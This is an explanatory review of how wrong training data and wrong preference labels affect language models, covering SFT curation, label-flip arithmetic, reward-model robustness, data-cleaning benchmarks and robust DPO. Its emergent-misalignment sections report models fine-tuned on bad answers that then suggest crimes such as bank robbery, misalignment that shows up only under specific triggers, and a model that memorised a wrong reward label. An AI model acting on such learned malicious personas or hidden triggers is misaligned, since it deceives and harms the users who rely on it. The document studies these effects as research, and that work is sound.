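Two studies from 2023 suggested that training on a few good examples can work better than training on many mediocre ones. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT grade Alpaca's 52,000 machine-written records and kept about 9,000. A model trained on these did better than one trained on the full set. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, most of them written by people. Human raters tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's data.

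Neither comparison isolates the effect of errors. Selecting records by grade also changes the length, style and difficulty of the answers, and LIMA's examples came from different sources. The T5 experiment by Weber-Genzel and colleagues tests the effect more directly because it changed only the faulty records, and it found almost no difference. This is a single comparison with an older model and an 8% error rate, but it suggests that the gains from curated sets may come more from better answers in general than from removing mistakes.

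In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10 and 25% correct and then leveled off. They identify 50% correct as the point above which models become reliable.

The paper contradicts itself on small amounts of bad data. The results section calls the effect of 10 to 25% wrong answers insignificant, while the conclusion calls it dramatic. The description of the curves supports the milder reading. The 100% correct point on each curve is the original GPT-4o without further training, so a gap between it and the model trained on 90% correct answers doesn't show that the 10% of wrong answers did the harm.

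### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on bad answers in one narrow domain can make it behave badly in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in models trained on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each subject, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

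These answers differ in content but share a tendency. Using a sparse autoencoder, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the trained models. They argue that the model learned such characters in pretraining. Making one of them more active lowers the loss by raising the probability of thousands of bad answers, but it also changes how the model answers everything else.

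The share of bad data needed for the effect varies widely:

| Bad answers | Rest of the data | Share of bad answers | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% | Mild misalignment | Wang and colleagues |
| Insecure code | Secure code | 75% | Mild misalignment | Wang and colleagues |
| Wrong advice on finance, health or law | Correct advice | Over 75% | Noticeable misalignment | Ouyang and colleagues |

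The two thresholds for health advice differ although both studies trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. One likely reason is that Ouyang and colleagues tested only the model's most likely answers, which hides behavior that appears occasionally. Wang and colleagues also found that with 5% bad data, the model's internal feature for questionable characters became more active while its misalignment score was still zero.

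Mixing bad answers with a different kind of good data can hide their effect on the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the code examples, 22.3% were misaligned after training with 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5% insecure code.

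As with T0's empty answers, a cue separated the bad examples from the good ones. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues used recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the remark was about a fishing trip. A dataset's overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to risk when the errors cluster in one subject or format.

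Mixing in ordinary chat data doesn't always hide the misalignment that bad data causes. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and 28.5% of its coherent answers to standard questions were misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), by contrast, only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned, and larger models were more susceptible.

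Such results are hard to compare because measurements differ. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that published misalignment rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off scores. Lost ability can also register as misalignment on the usual tests.

### Ordinary human errors

Most crowd errors are unintentional and vary from worker to worker, such as misspelling Iraq or picking the wrong brother as the eldest. In the experiments above, by contrast, a language model often wrote thousands of bad answers under the same instruction, and these answers made up a large share of the training data.

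Wang and colleagues trained models on answers and code written by people, including 5,039 poor answers to math questions and 6,000 functions with security flaws. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these came with garbled text. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Flawed human data produced only slightly more misalignment than good human data, and the feature for morally questionable characters stayed mostly inactive.

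The unfamiliar style of human text, rather than errors in it, may have caused the problem. GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the human datasets, and models trained on the rewritten versions were more coherent and less misaligned than models trained on the originals.

This is good evidence that ordinary mistakes don't have the same effect as deliberate bad advice, but it covers few kinds of human error. Wang and colleagues leave open whether more clearly malicious human data could cause emergent misalignment. The harmlessness part of HH may be closer to such data than Dolly is, since many of its machine-written chosen responses are harmful. Using them for SFT trains a model to imitate compliance with harmful requests, which is a shared pattern rather than scattered mistakes.

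## What do wrong preference labels do to a model?

Random mistakes in preference labels shrink the score differences a model learns but usually don't change how it ranks answers. Mistakes that tend to favor the same trait, such as length or a confident tone, teach the model to prefer that trait. Real datasets can contain both kinds of mistakes, and a noise rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Random flips

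Suppose that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and that a random error then swaps each label with probability $e$. The share of records that mark A as the better answer becomes

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p)$$

The first term is the votes for A that are recorded correctly, and the second is the votes for B that are recorded as votes for A. With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $q$ is 0.74. Training uses only the recorded votes, so a model trained with the usual preference loss fits $q$ instead of $p$, and the score difference it learns is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. In this example, the label errors reduce that difference from 2.20 to 1.05.

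| Flip rate | Difference if 99% prefer A | If 90% prefer A | If 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.60 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 1.52 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When fewer than 50% of labels are flipped, every difference stays positive, so a model with enough data still ranks A above B. But the differences shrink most for clear preferences. The difference in the first column is 11 times the one in the last without flips, but less than six times with 20% flips, so the model partly loses the distinction between a terrible answer and a slightly weaker one.

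Smaller reward differences also weaken the training that follows. In the penalised objective that reinforcement learning and DPO optimise, with a penalty weight of 1, a difference of 2.20 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 9, while a difference of 1.05 multiplies them by only 2.8. A developer can compensate by lowering the penalty weight, but this scales all the differences by the same factor, so it doesn't restore their proportions.

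Real datasets are also finite. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

so flips shrink A's lead over an even split by the factor $1-2e$. The number of labels needed to tell a small lead from chance grows roughly with the inverse square of that factor. It is 2.8 times as many at 20% flips, about 6 times at 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With a fixed amount of data, we should therefore expect little harm at first and a steep decline as the flip rate nears 50%.

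### Errors that favor one trait

Now suppose that, 20% of the time, raters pick the more confident answer without considering anything else. The table compares this habit with random flips at the same rate. Each number is the first answer's learned score minus the second's.

| Pair | No errors | Random flips | Habit of picking confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly better and more confident, against a worse answer | 2.20 | 1.05 | 2.44 |
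| Clearly better but less confident, against a worse answer | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| Slightly better but less confident, against a worse answer | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.08 |
| More confident, against an equally good answer | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

"Clearly better" means that 90% of careful raters would prefer the answer, and "slightly better" means 60%. In the third row, the habit reverses the ranking even though only a fifth of the choices are careless. In the last row, the model learns a preference where there should be none. Collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the same wrong share.

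### The experiments by Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues carried out an early controlled study of how the noise rate affects a trained language model. They used a T5 model with 770 million parameters and two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying to users in the helpfulness part of HH. After SFT, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A reward model with 11 billion parameters decided which answer in each pair was better, and one of three procedures then added errors:

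- Random noise flips each label with a fixed probability.
- Stochastic noise picks the winner with the Bradley-Terry formula, after dividing the score difference by a number called the temperature. Close pairs flip most often, and a higher temperature produces more flips.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing the two, as an inaccurate reward model might.

The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO and counted how often the large reward model scored its answers above the SFT model's. Ten more points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise, but with random labels the win rate fell below half. These results fit the derivation. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate.

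The loss at low noise rates may be mild partly because of how the study defines noise. At a temperature of 1, the stochastic procedure is the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO assumes. A temperature of 1.06 produced a noise rate of 30% for the HH replies, and 0.9 produced 20% for the summaries. Both temperatures are close to 1, so the labels are about what DPO's model predicts for raters whose scores match the reward model's. With enough data, DPO could recover those scores almost exactly.

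Gao and colleagues used the same reward model to label the training pairs and to grade the results. If that model gives long answers higher scores, training on its "clean" labels makes the T5 model write long answers, which then get higher grades. The win rate therefore measures how well DPO recovers the reward model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

None of the three procedures favors a particular trait, either. The study's conclusion that the rate of noise matters more than its type holds for errors that don't favor any trait, but it doesn't cover raters who reward confident answers.

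### A newer test with DPO

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a similar test with a different judge. They followed the recipe from *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 machine-rated pairs from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model judged the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts.

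| Labels flipped | Win rate against DPO on unflipped labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Performance drops by about four points with each of the first two increases in the flip rate and by seven with the third, so here too the harm grows as more labels are flipped. At each rate, three repeated runs differed by less than two points.

These win rates are not directly comparable with the much higher ones from Gao and colleagues, whose model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, because the opponents differ. Gao and colleagues compared the trained model with the one before preference training, so a 50% win rate means that training achieved nothing. Luo and colleagues' opponent was a model trained without the flips, so 50% there means that the flips did no harm. A model can lose to one trained on better labels and still be better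 than it was before preference training.

### Reward models and ranking accuracy

Studies of reward models often report that flipped labels do little damage. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets, including HH and UltraFeedback. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy at picking the chosen response. The researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

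Measuring the harm from flipped labels as a share of total accuracy understates it, because a model that guesses already scores 50%. If flipped labels reduce a reward model's accuracy from 70% to nine-tenths of that, or 63%, its lead over guessing falls from 20 percentage points to 13, a loss of more than a third.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities that the models assigned to the chosen responses clustered around 0.5. The derivation predicts this because $q$ can't exceed $1-e$. With 30% flips, a model that fits its data gives no answer more than a 70% chance of winning. For UltraFeedback, 30% flips also cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results from 0.183 to 0.086, because the models trained on the original labels were overconfident and the noise happened to correct some of that.

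In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu measured the score differences directly by flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels in HH and training two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. The average score difference between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16% flips for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since it puts the halving point between 19 and 25% for pairs on which up to 90% of raters agree. Ranking accuracy, however, fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flips, and for DeBERTa it stayed above 61% until 30% of the labels were wrong.

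Wu then used the damaged reward models to select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 HH prompts, a damaged reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and the undamaged one scored that answer. The benefit of selection shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% the chosen answers were no better than random ones. But every damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress even when the labels were random.

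A model trained on random preference labels still gives scores that correlate with answer length. The correlation was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them flipped. When the labels contain no usable pattern, the model seems to rely on something simple, such as length.

Wu flipped the labels on 30% of the pairs, choosing either those with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the learned differences, while flipping the clearest pairs left them largely intact. This result is hard to explain. Given the loss function, a reversed label should have more effect on a pair that the model ranks confidently, and Gao and colleagues found that noise concentrated on close pairs did no more harm than random noise. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns much of what it knows from close pairs. That would matter a great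 deal for real data, since raters make most of their inconsistent choices on such pairs, but the finding needs to be replicated.

### Replacing labels at random

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HelpSteer2's human preferences, which range from −3 to 3, using a loss that takes all seven levels into account. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have one better and one worse answer. The average score fell from 0.843 with the original training labels to 0.757 when half of them were replaced at random.

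However, replacing a label is not the same as flipping it. A random draw from seven levels keeps the original direction three times in seven, reverses it three times in seven and produces a tie once in seven. Replacing half the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of the pairs:

| Labels replaced | Pairs reversed | Pairs turned into ties | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
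| 25% | 11% | 4% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 0.532 |

The middle two columns follow from the seven-level scale and apply to pairs that originally had a preference. Read this way, the result agrees with the other studies. Scores decline slowly until about a third of the pairs have reversed labels, then fall sharply to roughly chance.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested "systematic shift noise", which moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. The average stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, even when every label moved. They attribute this stability to their method, which learns the boundaries between preference levels. A simpler explanation is that this noise never reverses a preference. A label of 1 becomes 0 or 2, and a label of 3 becomes 2 or stays at 3. The upward and downward moves also largely cancel out, so the test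 provides no evidence that reward models tolerate raters who consistently favor one trait.

The scores under shift noise were 0.828, 0.829, 0.808 and 0.846 as the share of moved labels rose from 25 to 100%. More noise can't plausibly have caused the final rise, so differences of two to four points are probably due to chance, including much of the drop from 0.843 to 0.804 in the table.

### A theory of when flips are harmless

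*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives conditions under which randomly flipping preference labels does almost no harm. The theory covers DPO and related losses over a limited number of training steps, since developers rarely train until the loss stops falling.

It assumes that the model represents prompts as points on a sphere, in two clusters that call for opposite answers. The error is the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, this error stays close to zero for flip rates up to

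$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of training pairs and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. The $O$ stands for an unspecified constant multiple. More pairs and tighter clusters both push the limit towards 50%. For loose clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, which contains the same inverse square as the simple derivation.

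Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama models to judge statements that express a particular attitude. One attitude was a willingness to make "acausal trades", a kind of cooperation between parties that can't communicate, and the other was a desire to remove safety precautions. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the average positive and negative statements were 18.3 units apart for the first attitude but only 5.1 for the second. As predicted, accuracy on the first stayed high at rates of flipped labels that lowered accuracy on the second. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and remained accurate with more labels flipped.

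These tasks are easier than comparing two long answers. In the theory, every prompt has the same two possible answers, each one token long, and the model only has to learn which type of prompt goes with which answer. The two answers in an HH pair often differ in several ways, and no single boundary separates good from bad. The theory explains why flipped labels can be harmless, but it doesn't provide a safe noise rate for such data.

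### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measure. Flipping fewer than 50% of the labels leaves the ranking of answers intact but shrinks the score differences between them, so studies of ranking accuracy report robustness, while studies of score differences or generated answers report damage. The two kinds of measure can also move in opposite directions. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of DPO on UltraFeedback. The version with the best test accuracy got more weak preferences right but fewer strong ones, which the paper reports can make the generated answers worse.

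The effect of added flips also depends on how many labels were already wrong. If 25% of a dataset's labels are wrong and a researcher flips 30% of all labels at random, some flips repair old errors. Together, the old errors and new flips multiply the leads by $(1-0.5)(1-0.6) = 0.2$, as a total flip rate of 40% would. Im and Li cited estimates that 25 to 30% of HH's labels are wrong, and avoided the dataset for this reason. An experiment on HH may therefore start well along the curve, where each additional flip does more harm. This fits the results of Shen and colleagues, whose predictions moved towards 0.5 faster for HH than for UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues' experiments started with no wrong labels, because their reward model defined which labels were correct.

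### A few hundred pairs about lists

Much smaller numbers of bad labels can change a model if they all point the same way. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with UltraFeedback pairs and removed those that contained lists. They then added pairs whose two answers were the same except that the chosen one was formatted as a list. To test the resulting reward models, they used 200 pairs that also differed only in format:

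| Added list pairs, as a share of the data | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The data had 71,600 pairs before the removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Bold text gave a similar result. The preference for it rose from 57.5% to 88% after the researchers added 0.7%.

The experiment made the bias unusually easy for the model to learn. The researchers had removed other examples with lists, so the added pairs were the model's only evidence about them, and the two answers in each pair differed only in format. In an ordinary dataset, lists would appear in many other pairs, in both good and bad answers. Still, wrong labels can determine what a model learns about a trait even when they make up less than 1% of a dataset, if they are almost all the evidence about that trait.

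Training then passed the bias on to language models. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to rank sets of five answers from a Llama model, then trained the model with DPO on the best and worst of each set. The model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training, even with the reward model that had seen none of the added pairs.

Luo and colleagues simulated both kinds of damage with a simple model that represents a preference as a vector in a space of answer features. Training can get the vector's length wrong, its angle wrong, or both. With correct labels, ordinary training missed the true direction by about 9 degrees. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, randomly flipped labels raised this error to 22 degrees, and flips tied to a feature unrelated to quality raised it to 34 degrees. The overall error, which also counts length, was similar for both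 kinds of flip. Random flips therefore did more of their damage by shortening the vector, as the derivation predicts, while flips tied to the unrelated feature did more by changing its direction.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tests language models on preference data where the probability that a label is flipped depends on the answers, for example on their length. As more labels were flipped, performance fell fastest with DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. Loss functions designed to tolerate noise did better.

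Human raters can introduce systematic errors without intending to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a rater's state while judging can shift preferences in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt. Raters who work under the same conditions may share the shift. The effect on any one pair is small, but reinforcement learning can make it much more visible because it searches for high-scoring answers.

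### A wrong reward label in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 describes the effect of one wrong label during reinforcement learning. The task was to find the area of a triangle. The correct answer was 24, but training mistakenly gave a higher reward for 48.

Anthropic often saw a behavior it calls "answer thrashing" on problems whose reward label was wrong. In the published transcript, the model works out several times that the area is 24, then writes 48. It notes the contradiction and writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." Its final text calculates 24 and, in the next line, gives the area as 48 square centimetres.

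The company's researchers found evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer. They traced its output of 48 back to an internal feature that promotes that number. This feature was active while the model was reading the problem, before it had calculated anything. They also applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activations in words, to a token in the problem statement. The oracle described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48.

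This was a wrong reward label in reinforcement learning, not a crowd worker's preference between two answers. It always favored the same wrong number for one problem, so the error rate for that problem was 100%. By contrast, when Afsharrad and colleagues replaced more labels at random, their reward models became less accurate on the training data, which suggests that those models did not memorise most of the wrong labels. The damage to Opus 4.6 was narrow, since the model could still do the arithmetic. Anthropic saw no answer thrashing of this kind when people used the model in ordinary pilot tests.

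## Is it better to remove, correct or train around bad examples?

A developer with a list of suspect preference pairs can delete them, flip their labels, or keep them and use a training loss that allows for some chance that any label is wrong. Deleting is usually safer than flipping, because deleting a correct pair loses only a little data, while flipping it adds an error. Flipping works better when most of the flagged labels are wrong. Error-tolerant losses have done well in some tests with artificially flipped labels, but there is less evidence that they help with the errors in real data.

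### A thousand pairs, 200 of them wrong

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are mislabelled, and a detector flags 200 pairs, of which 120 are mislabelled. Deleting the flagged pairs leaves 80 errors in 800 pairs, or 10%. Flipping their labels instead corrects 120 pairs but makes 80 correct ones wrong. With the 80 errors that the detector missed, that makes 160 errors in 1,000 pairs, or 16%.

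Flipping keeps more data, however, so the noise rates alone don't settle the matter. Since random errors shrink small leads by the factor $1-2e$, $N$ pairs with a noise rate of $e$ are worth about $N(1-2e)^2$ clean ones, which makes the uncleaned dataset worth 360. The value of the cleaned versions depends on how many of the 200 flagged labels are wrong:

| Flagged labels that are wrong | Noise rate after removal | Worth in clean pairs | Noise rate after flipping | Worth in clean pairs |
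|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 450 | 20% | 360 |
| 60% | 10% | 512 | 16% | 462 |
| 80% | 5% | 648 | 8% | 706 |
| 100% | 0% | 800 | 0% | 1,000 |

Flipping overtakes removal in this example when about 70% of the flagged labels are wrong. Below 50%, it adds more errors than it fixes.

The calculation assumes that every pair has a better answer. When both answers are equally bad, flipping replaces one arbitrary label with another, while removal gets rid of the pair.

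### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Five detectors each came in two versions, one that removed the flagged pairs and one that flipped their labels. The other three methods only removed data. Two of these kept about 6,000 prompts, chosen for the complexity or variety of their topics, without using the labels.

The benchmark uses HH and HelpSteer2 (human labels), UltraFeedback (GPT-4's ratings) and PKU-SafeRLHF, for which people and AI together labelled machine-written answers to harmful prompts. For each cleaned version, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average score for some of the methods:

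| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| All six reward models, remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| All six reward models, flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
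| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of the six reward models rejected gave the best average on all four datasets. Across the five detectors, removal beat flipping in 16 of 20 comparisons. Removal also beat no cleaning in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three. Overall, cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

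On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject roughly halved the reward, but removing the pairs that a majority rejects raised it by a third. The second set includes all of the first, so the number of wrong labels can't easily explain the difference. Yeh and Li report one score per setting, without a range from repeated runs, so it isn't clear how much of the difference is chance.

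Part of the benefit of cleaning may come from better prompts and answers rather than from fewer wrong labels. SFT used the same cleaned data, so deleting a pair also stopped the model from imitating its chosen response. Keeping only the most complex prompts raised the reward on HH, even though this method discarded more than 95% of the data and checked no labels.

Majority removal, the best method, also worked fairly well in other setups. With seven other preference-training algorithms, it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.920 to 4.305, on HelpSteer2 with an algorithm called CPO. With four other base models, it helped in 11 of 16 cases, including all eight on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF but only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

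Some detectors also require the developer to decide how much to remove. Yeh and Li report that removing 20 to 30% works best, but their figures only loosely support this. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the lowest reward gaps cut the average reward from 4.109 to 3.992 at 10% and to 3.731 at 40%. The main comparison favored these detectors by using the best percentage for each dataset, which a developer without test results wouldn't know.

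### When the cleaner and the grader are alike

In the noise experiments by Gao and colleagues, the same reward model labelled the data and graded the results, so its biases could raise the grades. PrefCleanBench used a grader that played no part in the cleaning, but such a grader can still share the biases of the cleaning methods.

This concern applies to public reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on very similar data. Three of the six voters that Yeh and Li took from the RewardBench leaderboard are versions of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

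Two further reward models graded the results. Majority removal ranked first in six of the eight combinations of grader and dataset. But according to one of these graders, no cleaning method improved on the original UltraFeedback data.

As a somewhat more independent check, GPT-4o compared each model's answers to 200 prompts with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. Majority removal won or tied 65 to 77% of the time, but it had the highest rate on only one of the four datasets. Counting ties as successes also makes every method look better. If 20% of the comparisons are ties, a model as good as its opponent scores 60%. Flipping by majority vote scored 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where its average reward was about half that of the model trained on uncleaned data.

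Cleaning data with a model similar to the grader doesn't guarantee a good grade, however. When GPT-4o used the same prompt to choose which pairs to remove and to grade the results, the models trained on the cleaned data won or tied only 49% of the time on HH and 47% on HelpSteer2.

### Human and AI checking in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues obtained better results from flipping, using labels that started from careful human checks. Their team at the company Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million to train reward models. The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds, each with four steps:

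1. People check a set of pairs under a strict protocol. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they make the final judgement themselves.
2. The team trains a reward model on pairs that language models have labelled and tests it on the human-checked pairs.
3. Software looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model finds difficult. It retrieves eight for each pair the model gets wrong. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$ above 0.5, it retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a probability of 0.9 leads to just one.
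4. Several language models label the retrieved pairs. Their prompt includes similar human-checked pairs as examples.

The second stage used no human labour. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's label, the software kept the pair without further checks. Otherwise, language models judged the pair. A separate reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, also helped select pairs. This method can process millions of pairs at low cost, but if the first-stage reward model makes the same error as the original label, the software keeps the mislabelled pair.

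Experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs suggest that quantity alone helped little. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the project's initial one, whereas adding curated pairs kept improving it. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

The researchers then flipped the labels of discarded pairs in which the human or AI judges had preferred the rejected response. Adding these pairs helped in every round. In the final version, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, and all seven scores improved.

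There are two likely reasons flipping worked better here than in PrefCleanBench. The judges had human-checked examples to guide them, so a larger share of the flips was probably correct. The project also trained reward models, which only learn to rank answers. In PrefCleanBench, flipping a pair changed which answer the language model imitated during SFT, and the newly chosen answer could be bad too.

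In a test of a single round, human filtering of new pairs raised the average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the language models similar pairs that humans had checked raised the score by 0.9 points over using their unaided labels.

A further experiment shows that the benefit of filtering depends heavily on how annotators work. The starting model scored 71.0. After filtering by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score was 71.4. It was 72.1 when annotators also saw a language model's notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, and 74.2 under the full protocol with search engines and AI assistants. The three groups of annotations covered different pairs, and reward models trained on these pairs before filtering had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is too small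 to show that they helped.

Shared preferences between judges and graders can't easily explain all of the improvement. One of the seven benchmarks tests whether a reward model ranks objectively correct answers above incorrect ones. Skywork's earlier model of the same size scored 62.5 on it, and the new one scored 83.4.

### Robust DPO

A developer who can't tell which labels are wrong can still correct for their average effect. In 2024, Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan published a loss for this purpose, known as robust DPO or rDPO. Let $e$ be the flip rate, $\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected})$ the usual DPO loss for a recorded pair, and $\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})$ the loss for the same pair with its label flipped:

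$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen}, \text{rejected}) - e\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected}, \text{chosen})}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, this is 1.33 times the usual loss minus 0.33 times the loss for the flipped label. To see why it works, suppose that A is the correct choice. The record shows A as chosen with probability $1-e$ and B with probability $e$. In the average over both cases, the terms for "B chosen" cancel, and the terms for "A chosen" add up to

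$$\frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,\mathcal{L}(A, B) = \mathcal{L}(A, B)$$

which is the usual loss with the correct label.

The formula requires the developer to know the flip rate and assumes the rate is the same for every pair. For a pair on which 90% of raters prefer A, 20% random flips reduce the learned score difference from 2.20 to 1.05, as before. Robust DPO restores the difference to 2.20 if the developer sets $e$ to 20%, but only to 1.39 if $e$ is set to 10%. At 30%, the correction is so strong that the loss falls without limit as the difference grows.

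The same thing happens when the assumed error rate is right on average but errors are unevenly spread. If raters mislabel this pair only 5% of the time, a setting of 20% again pushes the difference towards infinity.

In Yeh and Li's experiments on four real datasets without added label flips, robust DPO had a lower average reward than ordinary DPO on every dataset before cleaning, for example 4.240 against 6.001 on HH. Removing pairs by majority vote improved robust DPO every time, but it still scored below ordinary DPO trained on the uncleaned data. A different setting for the flip rate might have changed this.

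### Judging reliability pair by pair

Newer methods try to estimate how reliable each label is during training. PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, does this with the language model's own scores. For each pair, it subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and compares the difference with the recent average. A high difference suggests that the label is correct, a very low one suggests that it is flipped, and one near the average gives little evidence either way.

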